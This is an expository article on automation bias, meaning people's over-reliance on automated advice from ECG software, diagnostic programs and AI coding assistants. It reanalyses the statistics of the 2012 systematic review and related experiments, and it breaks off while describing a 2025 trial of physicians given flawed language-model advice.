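# Automation bias in clinical decision support and AI coding assistance: how often it occurs, what affects it and what reduces it

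## Automated advice and the errors people make with it

Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on automated advice. People with this bias use the advice instead of seeking and weighing information themselves, so they follow it when it is wrong and miss problems it fails to flag. Psychologists described the tendency in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s, and medical researchers later took it up. It now also matters to programmers, many of whom use AI tools that write code. *Automation bias* (2011; in print 2012), an early systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, drew on 74 studies, mostly from healthcare and aviation.

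Decision support systems are software that gives a person advice, alerts or interpretations but leaves the decision to that person. A familiar medical example is the computer reading on an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity recorded through electrodes on the skin. Above the tracing, the machine prints a line such as "atrial fibrillation" (an irregular heart rhythm) or "normal ECG". The hospital group NewYork-Presbyterian (2005) described computer rhythm readings as standard on most modern machines and often inaccurate. The software measures heart rate, intervals and the height of the waves, and labels values outside set limits. According to Emergency Medicine Cases, a teaching site for doctors, it cannot compare the tracing with the patient's earlier ones or take the patient into account. Doctors have reason to want the help, because reading an ECG is difficult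 and error-prone (Grundgeiger, Dering and colleagues, 2025, *Tell Me or Show Me*). But computer misreadings are common, and they make doctors' own readings worse (Southern and Arnsten, 2009, *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*).

The other example is a code suggestion in an editor. A coding assistant is an AI tool that suggests or writes code for a programmer to accept, change or reject. The programmer types the first line of a function, the assistant displays the rest in grey, and the programmer can accept it with one keystroke. Some assistants also review finished code and comment on problems they detect. A doctor can check an ECG reading against the tracing it labels, but a code suggestion is itself the product, so a programmer who wants other evidence about it often has to create that evidence by writing a test or working out what the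 code should do.

### Commission and omission errors

A commission error is acting on automated advice that is wrong. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it.

A doctor makes a commission error by prescribing a blood thinner because the ECG printout lists "atrial fibrillation", even though the tracing shows a regular rhythm. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted wrong computer diagnoses of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases, with unnecessary drug treatment in 10 percent. A doctor makes an omission error by missing early signs of a heart attack because the printout lists nothing abnormal, when the same doctor would have spotted them on an unlabelled tracing.

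In the editor, a programmer makes a commission error by accepting a suggested database query that pastes a visitor's input straight into the command, which lets an attacker run commands of his own. If the same programmer asks the assistant to review a change, gets no comment about a missing permission check and releases the code, that is an omission error. SSW's *Do you avoid Automation Bias?*, a guidance page from a software consultancy, offers much the same pair: accepting a flawed suggestion, and shipping flawed code because the review function of Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, approved it. (These are illustrations. They carry no information about how often either error occurs.)

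The two errors can be hard to separate. A doctor who sends a patient home after the software reports "Normal ECG" has in a sense followed its advice, but the fault lies in something the software failed to detect. Goddard's (2012) doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, which contains a longer version of the review, counts such cases as omission errors. Meyer's work on warning systems distinguishes compliance, which means acting because a warning sounds, from reliance, which in Meyer's narrow sense means doing nothing because none does. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) matches undue compliance to commission errors and undue reliance to omission errors.

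### The cockpit experiments

Both definitions come from a research programme that the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka ran with NASA in the 1990s. Airlines had automated more and more of the flight deck to reduce human error, and the researchers studied whether the automation introduced errors of its own. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots of "glass cockpits", in which computer screens replace dials, through simulated flights with opportunities for both kinds of error. They defined automation bias as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a heuristic being a mental shortcut. Alberdi and colleagues credit Mosier's group with coining the term, while Goddard credits a 1999 paper by Skitka's group.

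The experiment that best shows the logic is in *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA. In it, 80 undergraduates steered a simulated aircraft with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges. Over eight trials they had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong recommendation for six others. Skitka told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

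The aid helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. But of the six events that the aid did not announce, aided students missed an average of 2.44 and unaided students 0.18. Skitka reports these results as 65 percent and 97 percent accuracy, although 2.44 misses out of six is about 59 percent accuracy. Both groups had the same events and gauges, so it is hard to attribute the difference to general inattention. Aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Students without the aid received no instructions to follow, so this figure has no comparison group and Skitka treats it only as a base rate.

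The students underestimated the aid's reliability. It announced 94 percent of events, but they put the figure at about 81 percent on average. They still followed it when it contradicted gauges that they knew to be accurate.

In Skitka's definition, a person who makes a commission error follows an automated instruction without verifying it against other available information, or in spite of that information. Following wrong advice therefore counts as automation bias only if the person had other evidence that could have revealed the mistake. A doctor who had only the printed label, with no tracing and no patient to examine, might reasonably follow it and still be wrong.

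### Complacency, and ignoring good advice

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system too little to notice its failures. A doctor on a crowded shift who stops opening the ECG tracings that the machine has marked normal is complacent, as is a programmer who answers email while a coding agent (a coding assistant that plans, edits files and runs commands over many steps with little input) works through a task. Automation bias can occur without any lapse in monitoring, as when a doctor with plenty of time studies a single ECG, doubts the printed label and defers to it anyway.

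Papers differ on how to separate automation bias from complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, link complacency to situations where several tasks compete for a person's attention, and attribute both complacency and automation bias to the way people allocate attention. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes the clinical case, in which people are least likely to catch errors when the system has usually been reliable, several tasks are running at once and the shift is nearly over. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, instead classify by the type of failure, so that wrong advice triggers automation bias and missing advice reveals complacency. This scheme is simple, but it excludes omission errors from automation bias, where Mosier and Skitka had included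 them. It seems better to classify errors by what the person does, and to accept that an omission error can come from either automation bias or complacency. Goddard's thesis is close to this position, as it includes studies of complacency because the outcomes overlap, but examines them separately.

Alberdi and colleagues object to the word "complacency" because it implies that the user is at fault, when the tool's design may be the problem. They cite work by Wickens and Dixon in which users knew that a diagnostic aid was unreliable but relied on it anyway to save effort for other tasks. That could be a reasonable tradeoff for a busy person, even if it sometimes leads to an error.

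Researchers often call over-reliance on automation "misuse" and its opposite, ignoring good advice, "disuse", terms that Parasuraman and Riley introduced in 1997. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024), a study of hiring software, describes disuse as under-relying on automation even when more reliance would improve performance. Disuse is common in hospitals, where, as Goddard notes, clinicians routinely disable or ignore alarms, and most of the literature on faulty use of automation concerns it. The two errors have to be counted together, because a warning label that made doctors distrust every computer reading would reduce commission errors but also lead them to reject correct readings. The goal is calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how often the system is right.

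### How good averages hid the new errors

Designers of clinical decision support hoped to reduce medical error, and most early studies found that clinicians performed better with the software than without it. Goddard and colleagues studied automation bias because such results can conceal harm. If researchers report only average accuracy, the decisions that the software improved hide the smaller number that it made worse.

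In a 1999 study by Friedman and colleagues, described in Goddard's thesis, doctors worked through cases with one of two diagnostic programs. In 12 percent of cases, doctors added the correct diagnosis to their list after consulting the program. In 6 percent, they dropped a correct diagnosis in favour of a wrong one from the program. The net gain was 6 percent, but that figure alone doesn't show that one decision got worse for every two that got better.

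Computer advice has a similar effect on ECG reading. In *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017), access to the computer's proposals raised diagnostic accuracy overall, but a single incorrect proposal lowered it substantially. Alberdi and colleagues studied breast screening software that marks suspicious areas on X-ray images. Earlier studies had concluded that the marks helped on average or made no difference, but the new analysis showed that they reduced some readers' errors on some images and increased some readers' errors on others. Some of the harm occurred among readers who reported that they mistrusted the tool, which suggests that scepticism alone is not enough protection.

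### The before-and-after test

Researchers can separate the harm from the benefit by asking a person for an answer, showing them the advice, and asking again. Each case then falls into one of four groups.

| First answer | Answer after advice | Usual name | What it indicates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | None | The person kept a correct answer, perhaps against wrong advice |
| Wrong | Right | Positive consultation | The advice probably corrected an error |
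| Right | Wrong | Negative consultation | The advice probably caused an error |
| Wrong | Wrong | None | The person was already in error before the advice appeared |

Only a change from a right answer to a wrong one is evidence that the advice caused the error. The first answer is a proxy for what the person would have decided alone, which in these cases was correct. If a doctor misreads an ECG, then sees a computer reading with the same mistake and keeps the original answer, the doctor would have made the error without the advice. A study that counted how often people agree with wrong advice would include this case and overstate the effect of the advice. Goddard therefore calls changes from right to wrong, or negative consultations, the "clearest measure" of automation bias.

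The table leaves out whether the advice was right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) uses a scheme by Schemmer and colleagues that includes this. In the scheme, people over-rely on a system when their first answer is correct but they switch to a wrong one after wrong advice. They under-rely on it when they keep a wrong first answer despite correct advice. The scheme draws no conclusion when the first answer and the advice agree, because the person may have relied on the system or merely have thought the same thing. The rate of over-reliance also looks larger when it is calculated only from cases with wrong advice. If a system is wrong in 10 of 100 cases and people switch from a right answer to a wrong one in 5 of those 10, the rate is 5 percent of all cases but 50 percent of cases with wrong advice.

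A strict version of this test needs a control group that answers twice without advice, because people sometimes change a correct answer on second thoughts. Goddard points out that most studies reporting negative consultations did so incidentally and without such a control. In ordinary work, there is also often no first answer to record. The ECG reading is already on the page when the doctor picks it up, and the code suggestion appears before the programmer has written an alternative. In those cases, researchers can instead compare people who receive wrong advice with people who receive none. The 2012 review's estimate that wrong advice raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent comes from four such studies.

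### Mediators and moderators

Wrong advice has been shown to cause errors, and Goddard and colleagues found factors that make this effect larger or smaller. They call these factors "mediators", a term that can mislead readers who know it from statistics.

In statistics, a mediator is a step on the causal path between a cause and its effect. If a wrong ECG label leads doctors to spend less time on the tracing, and the shorter look leads them to miss the true diagnosis, time spent on the tracing is a mediator. A moderator changes the strength of an effect but need not be a step on that path. If wrong labels raised the error rate by 30 percentage points among trainees and by 10 among cardiologists, experience would be a moderator but not a mediator, because the label does not change how experienced a doctor is.

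Most of the factors in the review, including experience, workload and task complexity, are moderators in this sense. ("Effect modifiers", a term used at one point in Goddard's thesis, is more accurate.) Trust can be a moderator, such as a doctor's settled opinion of computers, but it could also be a step towards the mistake, such as the confidence that a particular printed reading inspires.

Whether a factor is a moderator or a mediator affects how a finding about it can be used. To show that a factor is a moderator, a researcher compares the effect of wrong advice at different levels of the factor, for example in trainees and in specialists. To show mediation, the researcher must measure the intermediate step and establish that the advice changes it and that it in turn changes the decision. Evidence that trainees follow wrong readings more often than cardiologists identifies who is at risk,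 but it does not establish whether the trainees looked at the tracing too briefly or looked long enough and did not trust what they saw. Those two problems would call for different remedies.

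## How the 2012 review pooled the evidence on wrong advice

The review's 26 percent estimate comes from four of the 74 studies that Goddard and colleagues collected. The other 70 supply most of the review's evidence on experience, workload and remedies, but most of them came from outside healthcare, had no group working without advice, or did not count the decisions that followed wrong advice.

### Finding the 74 studies

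Between September 2009 and January 2010, the reviewers searched five databases that cover medicine, nursing, psychology and engineering. They looked for papers on automation or decision support that also dealt with human factors and errors, and ran another search for phrases such as "automation bias", "complacency" and "over reliance". They accepted papers from any date, but only in English.

The search returned 13,821 records. The reviewers ruled out all but 467 from their titles and abstracts, and chose 119 of these to read in full. They kept 64, then added nine papers found through citation searches and one through personal correspondence, for a total of 74.

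The review included only empirical studies of how people used automated advice. A study could compare decisions made with and without advice, track people's answers before and after they received it, or record how often they checked it. Participants could be students or experts, in laboratories or workplaces. The reviewers left out purely technical papers, studies of group decisions, and comparisons of a program's accuracy with a person's. They also left out studies that reported only final outcomes, such as patients' health, because outcomes alone do not show how many doctors followed a wrong alert.

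Healthcare alone offered little evidence, so the reviewers accepted studies from any field. According to the year-by-year counts in the longer version of the review, 31 of the 74 studies came from healthcare, including 14 on software that marks suspicious areas in medical images. Another 27 came from aviation, and the remaining 16 from military tasks, general computer use and other fields. A cockpit alarm that interrupts a pilot is very different from a line of print above an ECG, so a rate measured with one may not apply to the other.

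A second reader checked the screening on a sample of 100 abstracts, 13 of which the first reader had judged relevant. The second reader picked 17, including all 13, so the two agreed on 96 abstracts. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because most abstracts were irrelevant and both readers rejected most of them. Two people who picked 13 and 17 abstracts at random would agree on about 74. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, divides the agreement gained over chance by the most that anyone could gain:

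(0.96 − 0.744) / (1 − 0.744) = 0.84

This kappa is high. The longer version of the review gives the raw agreement as 87 percent, which does not match its own counts, but the kappa is correct. The check covered only the choice of relevant abstracts, not the extraction of numbers from the papers, and the review made an extraction error for at least one of the four pooled studies.

### Four comparisons with and without advice

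The reviewers pooled four healthcare studies with high quality scores and similar methods. Each study presented the computer's output as text that did not interrupt the user, and included a comparison group or condition without that output.

A 1995 experiment by Hillson and colleagues influenced the pooled result most. Forty family doctors and general internists read ten short case descriptions with ECGs and gave their diagnoses. The ECGs included a computer report for 21 of the doctors but not for the other 19. Doctors with the reports were more than twice as likely to reach the correct diagnosis. But three of the ten reports were misleading, and the pooled analysis uses only the diagnoses from those three cases.

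Tsai and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2003 with 30 internal medicine residents (doctors in specialist training). The ECGs contained 54 findings, and the computer was wrong about 12 of them. Residents misread those 12 findings in 78 of 180 attempts without the computer's interpretation and in 93 of 180 with it.

In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, Southern and Arnsten used a single ECG. Residents at teaching conferences heard about a patient with chest pain and took a handout from a concealed stack. Some handouts had a computer label with a diagnosis of acute heart attack, and the others had none. The patient actually had pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart. The right answers were that the ECG was not diagnostic and that she needed minimal treatment.

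The fourth study is a 2006 conference paper by Sowan. Nurses from a children's intensive care unit checked the settings of drug infusion pumps against doctors' orders, which were either computerised or handwritten. The nurses missed 38 of 72 wrongly set pumps when the orders were computerised, and 29 of another 72 when the orders were handwritten.

The reviewers entered the four studies as follows.

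| Study | Errors with advice | Errors without advice | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hillson | 55 of 63 (87%) | 40 of 57 (70%) | 1.24 (1.02 to 1.51) | 43.4% |
| Southern and Arnsten | 45 of 112 (40%) | 25 of 98 (26%) | 1.57 (1.05 to 2.37) | 9.8% |
| Sowan | 38 of 72 (53%) | 29 of 72 (40%) | 1.31 (0.92 to 1.87) | 12.8% |
| Tsai | 93 of 180 (52%) | 78 of 180 (43%) | 1.19 (0.96 to 1.48) | 34.0% |
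| All four | 231 of 427 (54%) | 172 of 407 (42%) | 1.26 (1.11 to 1.44) | 100% |

### Calculating the risk ratio

The risk ratio is the error rate with advice divided by the error rate without it. For Hillson's doctors:

(55/63) / (40/57) = 0.873 / 0.702 = 1.24

A ratio of 1 would mean that the advice made no difference, so these doctors were 24 percent more likely to be wrong when they had the misleading report.

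The 95 percent interval shows how much chance could have moved that number. Statisticians calculate it on the logarithm of the ratio, because ratios are lopsided: a halving of risk is 0.5 and a doubling is 2, which are not equally far from 1, whereas their logarithms are equally far from 0. The natural logarithm of 1.24 is 0.218. Its standard error depends only on the four counts:

√(1/55 − 1/63 + 1/40 − 1/57) = 0.099

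The interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 0.218, from 0.025 to 0.412. Converted back to ratios, it runs from 1.02 to 1.51. It only just excludes 1, so Hillson's result alone is weak evidence of harm.

The reviewers averaged the logarithms of the studies' risk ratios and gave more weight to the more precise studies. Each study's weight is 1 divided by the square of its standard error. Hillson's study has a weight of about 102 out of a total of 236, or 43 percent. It has more weight than Tsai's despite having fewer observations, because the ratio of two error rates varies less by chance when errors are very common. The weighted average is 0.234, which corresponds to a risk ratio of 1.26, with an interval from 1.11 to 1.44.

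The reviewers used a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ between studies and widens the confidence interval if the results vary more than chance would explain. The results of these four studies did not vary that much, so the model did not widen the interval. With only four studies, however, the analysis could easily have missed real differences between them.

### What "26 percent" refers to

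The 26 percent is a relative increase. In the raw totals, people were wrong in about 42 percent of cases without advice and 54 percent with wrong advice, a difference of 12 percentage points. About one in eight or nine pieces of wrong advice therefore led to an error that would not otherwise have occurred. The 26 percent does not mean that doctors follow wrong advice 26 percent of the time, or that 26 percent of decisions are wrong because of the software.

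These figures also apply only to cases where the advice was wrong. If a program gave wrong advice in 10 of every 100 cases and had the same effect as in the pooled studies, it would add roughly one wrong decision per 100 cases. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many errors the program prevents in the other 90.

A relative increase is hard to carry over to other tasks, because it depends on how often people are wrong without help. Hillson's unaided doctors made the misleading report's mistake in 70 percent of cases, so even if every doctor with a report had followed it, the ratio could not have exceeded 1.43. In easier tasks, the same number of additional errors produces a much larger ratio. In 2007, Rovira and colleagues had 18 students make targeting decisions in a simulated military exercise. The students were wrong about 11 percent of the time without help and 30 percent of the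 time with wrong advice, nearly three times as often. The pooled 26 percent increase is therefore a poor guide to work that people normally get right, and the difference in percentage points is at least as useful.

The pooled analysis may also understate how strongly wrong advice influences people, because for Tsai's residents the reviewers counted every wrong reading, including those that differed from the computer's. Tsai reported that residents agreed with the computer's mistake 67.7 percent of the time when they saw it and 34.6 percent when they did not. These percentages match 63 of the 93 wrong readings with advice and 27 of the 78 without. If that reconstruction is right, the advice increased the number of readings with the computer's mistake from 27 to 63, while other mistakes fell from 51 to 30. Some residents replaced an error of their own with the computer's. That made them no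 less accurate, so it hardly affects the risk ratio, but it is a sign that they relied on the advice.

### Two doubtful rows

The row for Southern and Arnsten does not match their paper. They tested 105 residents, of whom 56 had the wrong label and 49 had none. The pooled analysis lists 112 and 98, twice as many.

*Article review* (2010), a doctor's blog post about the experiment, helps to explain this. It reports that 48 residents misread the ECG as diagnostic of a heart attack or poor blood supply to the heart. Of these, 54 percent of the residents with the label and 25 percent of those without it recommended urgent revascularization, a procedure to restore blood flow through a blocked artery. Across all residents, 17 with the label and 5 without it recommended the procedure. The only split of the 48 that fits these figures is 28 with the label and 20 without. Adding misreadings to recommendations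 gives 28 + 17 = 45 and 20 + 5 = 25, which are the two error counts in the pooled analysis. The reviewers therefore seem to have counted each resident twice, once for the reading and once for the treatment.

The longer version of the review also gives the sizes of this study's two groups, 56 and 49, as the numbers of wrong readings. Its summary table lists 110 physicians and a false label of atrial fibrillation, but the original abstract lists 105 residents and a false label of acute ischaemia (poor blood supply to the heart).

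Combining the two outcomes also hides how differently the label affected them. The label had no significant effect on how residents read the ECG, but it tripled recommendations for urgent revascularization, from 10 percent to 30 percent. On the reconstructed counts, 50 percent misread the ECG with the label and 41 percent without it, a risk ratio of 1.22 with an interval from 0.80 to 1.88. The ratio of 1.57 in the pooled analysis combines the two outcomes, so it doesn't measure the label's effect on either one.

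Sowan's study raises a different problem, because the nurses probably received no wrong advice. *Impact of computerized orders for pediatric continuous drug infusions* (Sowan, Gaffoor and colleagues, 2010) appears to be a fuller report of the same work. The mistakes were in the pump settings, which the nurses checked against the order, so a nurse who missed a wrong setting had not followed wrong advice from the computer. Sowan and colleagues link the high error rate to manual calculations and inconsistent use of the computerised orders. The earlier paper similarly reports that nurses who used a calculator instead of the dose table in the computerised order tended to make more mistakes, so relying more on the computer might have helped them.

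The nurses finished faster with computerised orders, in about six minutes instead of nine, so they may have checked less carefully. But less careful checking is closer to complacency than to acting on wrong advice, so it does not belong in an estimate of how often people follow such advice.

Correcting these two problems does not change the review's pooled ratio much. Without Sowan's study, and with each of Southern and Arnsten's residents counted once, the ratio is about 1.22 (1.06 to 1.40) if the outcome is the reading of the ECG and about 1.28 (1.02 to 1.60) if it is the recommended treatment. But the three remaining experiments are all on ECGs, so we can infer little from them about prescribing, X-rays or other kinds of medical advice.

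### Few people and fewer mistakes

Of the 834 observations in the table, 690 came from just 175 doctors reading ECGs. Hillson's 40 doctors each appear three times, Southern and Arnsten's 105 residents twice, and Tsai's 30 residents twelve times. The formula for the standard error treats all the observations as independent. But a doctor who trusts computers too much in one case will probably do so in others, so three answers from one doctor carry less information than single answers from three doctors.

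A common correction multiplies the variance (the square of the standard error) by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between them. Hillson's doctors gave three answers each, so a correlation of only about 0.14 would lower the bottom of that study's interval to 1. The pooled result is less sensitive to this correction. All four variances would need to be about 3.4 times as large for its interval to reach 1, and Hillson's could at most triple. Sowan's crossover design had the same nurses work with both kinds of order, so a proper analysis could have made that result more precise. The true pooled interval is probably wider than 1.11 to 1.44, but it probably still excludes 1.

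A more serious limit is that the three ECG experiments contain only 16 computer mistakes: three misleading reports, one false label and 12 wrong findings. The results of another experiment may depend heavily on which mistakes the researchers choose.

In one of Hillson's three cases, 16 of 21 doctors with the misleading report made the error it contained, compared with 8 of 19 without it. In the other two, the figures were 19 of 21 against 15 of 19, and 20 of 21 against 17 of 19, and neither difference was statistically significant. Most doctors got those two cases wrong even without the report, so it could add few errors. An absurd report would presumably do little harm either, because doctors would reject it. Wrong advice may be most dangerous when it is plausible and a competent person would usually avoid the mistake without it.

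### Accuracy and missing studies

Goddard and colleagues found that researchers rarely reported how accurate their decision support systems were. People may rely more on a system that is right 95 percent of the time than on one that is often wrong. Without knowing the accuracy, it is hard to tell whether users who make many errors are reasonably trusting a good system or failing to notice a bad one. Goddard's later experiment with general practitioners fixed the accuracy at 70 percent for this reason.

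The accuracy of the computer's advice can be calculated for the three ECG experiments, and it varies widely. Hillson's reports were misleading in three of ten cases, and Tsai's computer was wrong on 22 percent of findings. Southern and Arnsten's residents saw one label, which was false. They could not learn from the experiment how far to trust the software, so they had to rely on the opinion of ECG machines they had formed in the hospital.

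It is also unclear how many unfavourable or uninteresting results never reached the reviewers. Researchers often check for publication bias with a funnel plot, a graph of each study's result against its precision. The plot tends to look lopsided if small studies with unremarkable results are missing. The reviewers acknowledged that four studies were too few for a funnel plot.

The pooled average would be too high if the reviewers first picked out the papers that had found harm. According to the longer version of the review, four healthcare papers found that accuracy fell with wrong advice compared with a control group, and the reviewers pooled those four. They justified the choice by the studies' design and quality. The review doesn't show whether the results also influenced the choice, since it lists no controlled healthcare study that met the same criteria and found no harm.

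### Right answers that became wrong

The review's other estimate avoids one weakness of the pooled analysis because it counts only people who had the right answer before they consulted the computer. In four studies, 6 to 11 percent of cases were negative consultations, in which people changed a right answer to a wrong one after consulting the computer. Friedman's study of diagnostic programs had the lowest rate, at 6 percent.

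In *Clinician performance and prominence of diagnoses*, Berner and Maisiak (2003) also studied a diagnostic program, which displayed some diagnoses more prominently than others. Doctors changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in 21 of 272 cases (8 percent).

Westbrook and colleagues tested an online information service with 75 clinicians in 2005. Correct answers rose from 29 percent to 50 percent. Clinicians corrected a wrong answer in 33 percent of cases and abandoned a right one in 7 percent. In a smaller 2006 study by McKibbon, 23 doctors searched for answers to clinical questions using online resources they chose. They had 18 of 46 answers right before the search and 19 after it, because six answers improved and five got worse.

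The 11 percent at the top of the range comes from McKibbon's five answers. With so few answers, the interval around that figure runs from roughly 5 to 23 percent, so the apparent difference between 6 and 11 percent means very little.

These percentages are also shares of all cases, although a person can abandon a right answer only after giving one. As shares of correct first answers, the rates are far higher than 6 to 11 percent. Westbrook's clinicians were right at first in less than a third of cases, and they abandoned about a quarter of those answers. McKibbon's doctors abandoned 5 of their 18 correct first answers, or 28 percent.

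Still, some of these changes are probably not automation bias. Westbrook and McKibbon studied tools for finding medical literature, which do not usually recommend an answer. A doctor who misunderstands an accurate article has made a mistake while using a computer but has not followed wrong advice from it. Berner's and Friedman's results are more relevant because their programs proposed diagnoses. None of the four studies had a control group to rule out participants changing their answers without the computer's influence.

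The 6 to 11 percent and the 26 percent are also not comparable. The 6 to 11 percent is a share of all cases, including those where the computer was right or offered nothing useful, while the 26 percent is a relative increase in errors among cases where the reviewers took the computer to be wrong.

### Mixed results from radiology

Results were inconsistent across studies of computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on medical images. These studies mostly report sensitivity, the share of diseased patients or abnormalities that a reader detects, and specificity, the share of healthy cases that the reader correctly clears. Sensitivity falls when readers miss a cancer because the software did not mark it, and specificity falls when they accept false marks.

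Goddard and colleagues list four studies in which inaccurate software lowered both sensitivity and specificity, and four in which readers found more disease but also raised more false alarms. In a 2008 study by Petrick and colleagues, four radiologists looked for polyps in CT scans of the bowel. With the software, their sensitivity rose by about 15 percentage points and their specificity fell by 14. Much of this change came from one reader, who detected 18 of 21 cases in the group with the smallest polyps, up from 12, but correctly cleared only 23 of 39 negative cases, down from 33.

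In two other studies, false marks did not make radiologists less accurate. Moberg and colleagues tested three breast-screening radiologists in 2001 with software that had a specificity of only 38 percent, and the specificity of all three radiologists rose slightly. In a 1996 study, Kobayashi and colleagues found that false marks on chest X-rays did not harm the performance of sixteen radiologists. They suggested that the marks were easy to dismiss because they did not look like the things people mistake for lung nodules. This fits Hillson's cases, where the effect of the computer's mistake depended on how tempting the mistake was.

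A fall in specificity can have causes other than automation bias. Software that marks many areas may make a radiologist more willing to call patients back, which would increase both detections and false alarms. Researchers cannot identify automation bias from average sensitivity and specificity alone. They need to know whether readers changed their minds about the specific areas that the software marked wrongly, or missed the specific cancers that it left unmarked.

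### Conflicting rates in aviation

The aviation studies in the review differed on whether commission or omission errors were more common. Skitka's students made more commission errors. In her experiment comparing pairs with people working alone, published in 2000, participants followed an average of 3.25 of six wrong instructions and missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events. By contrast, the review reports an omission rate of 55 percent and a commission rate of zero for Mosier's 1997 experiment with 25 professional pilots.

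The zero is hard to reconcile with the review's own notes on that experiment. A false engine-fire message appeared for 21 of the pilots, and all 21 eventually shut down the engine, although they had been told that such a message was not sufficient grounds without other signs of fire. By the definition used for Skitka's students, every pilot who could have made a commission error made one. In a later experiment by Mosier and colleagues, every pilot flying alone and all but two of the two-person crews also shut down an engine after a false fire message.

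If these count as commission errors, wrong instructions caused errors more often than missing instructions did, both for Mosier's pilots and for Skitka's students. The exact rates are still not comparable. Skitka's students had six chances to follow a wrong instruction about a gauge, and the correct reading was always on the screen. Each of Mosier's pilots had one chance, during an aborted landing in the crew experiment, when ignoring a real fire could have been far worse than shutting down a healthy engine.

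## How often clinicians follow wrong advice in experiments since the review

Goddard's later experiment with general practitioners also recorded every doctor's answer before and after the advice appeared. The advice was right 70 percent of the time.

Twenty-six general practitioners from Britain's National Health Service each worked through 20 prescribing scenarios online. For each one, they wrote down what they would prescribe, saw a recommendation from a simulated decision support system, and could then change their answer. The recommendation was right in 364 of the 520 decisions and wrong in the other 156.

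Overall, the advice raised accuracy from 50.4 percent to 58.3 percent. Doctors corrected 68 wrong answers but abandoned 27 right ones. Fifteen of the 26 doctors abandoned at least one right answer, so the harm was not limited to a few gullible people.

### Three rates from the same 27 errors

Doctors gave up a right answer after wrong advice in 27 of the 520 decisions, or 5.2 percent, slightly below the 6 to 11 percent in the review's before-and-after studies. Only 156 of the decisions involved wrong advice, and the 27 are 17.3 percent of those. In some of the 156, the doctor's first answer was already wrong, but Goddard does not report how many. If about half of the first answers in these cases were right, as in the experiment as a whole, doctors gave up 27 of roughly 78 right answers, or about 35 percent.

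A hospital needs the 5.2 percent figure to estimate how many extra errors a system with this error rate would cause. The 35 percent is a better guide to how easily doctors give up a right answer when they see wrong advice. Goddard describes the 17.3 percent as the share of wrong advice that doctors followed, but the true share is probably higher, because the figure leaves out doctors who switched from their own wrong answer to the system's.

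The marking scheme may have inflated the number of changes. When a doctor first named the right drug without a dose, Goddard marked that answer wrong if the doctor added the correct dose after seeing the advice, and right if the doctor added an incorrect one. A fixed scheme would have recorded fewer changes in both directions. The doctors were also volunteers. A mailing agency emailed 3,005 general practitioners, and only 23 clicked through to the study.

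### How accurate advice has to be

Goddard's figures also allow a rough estimate of how accurate advice must be to do more good than harm. Suppose that all the corrections came from right advice and all the lost answers from wrong advice. Each piece of right advice then produced 68/364 = 0.187 corrections, and each piece of wrong advice produced 27/156 = 0.173 losses. If p is the share of advice that is right, gains and losses balance when

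0.187p = 0.173(1 − p)

which gives p = 0.173 / (0.187 + 0.173) = 0.48. On these assumptions, the advice helps on balance when it is right more than about 48 percent of the time.

This illustration can't serve as a safety standard because it treats every error as equally harmful, although a spoiled prescription could kill a patient and a corrected one might only save some money. It also assumes that doctors would respond the same way however accurate the system was, which is unlikely.

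The threshold is low largely because the scenarios were hard. Assuming doctors started out correct half the time whether the advice was right or wrong, they adopted right advice in about 37 percent of the cases they had wrong and wrong advice in about 35 percent of the cases they had right, so they hardly distinguished between the two. When people accept right and wrong advice equally readily, the break-even threshold equals their own accuracy, provided that the system's mistakes are unrelated to theirs. Doctors who are right 90 percent of the time can gain from right advice in only 10 percent of cases but can lose from wrong advice in the other 90 percent, so the advice would have to be right 90 percent of the time to avoid making them less accurate.

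### Trust and experience among the general practitioners

Doctors who said they generally trusted decision support changed their answers no more often than the others. But the 18 doctors who trusted this particular simulator made more changes than the eight who did not. Goddard asked about the simulator after the scenarios, so some doctors may have said they trusted it because they had often followed its advice.

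More experienced doctors changed fewer answers, with a correlation of −0.61 between years of practice and number of changes. Their first answers were not measurably more accurate, so there is little reason to think they changed fewer because they knew more. A doctor who rarely changes an answer also misses the benefit of correct advice.

Less experienced doctors lost more right answers, as did doctors who trusted the simulator, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.07 for each). These p-values match one-sided tests, which check for a difference in only one direction. The usual two-sided tests would give about 0.14 for each. With 26 doctors and 27 lost answers, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

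### Flawed advice from language models

Doctors can now also get advice from large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. In 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan of flawed advice from such a model. They reported it in a preprint (a paper posted before peer review), *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, and the journal NEJM AI published the trial in 2026.

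The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, one of the models used in ChatGPT. Half of the physicians could see the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored the physician's possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

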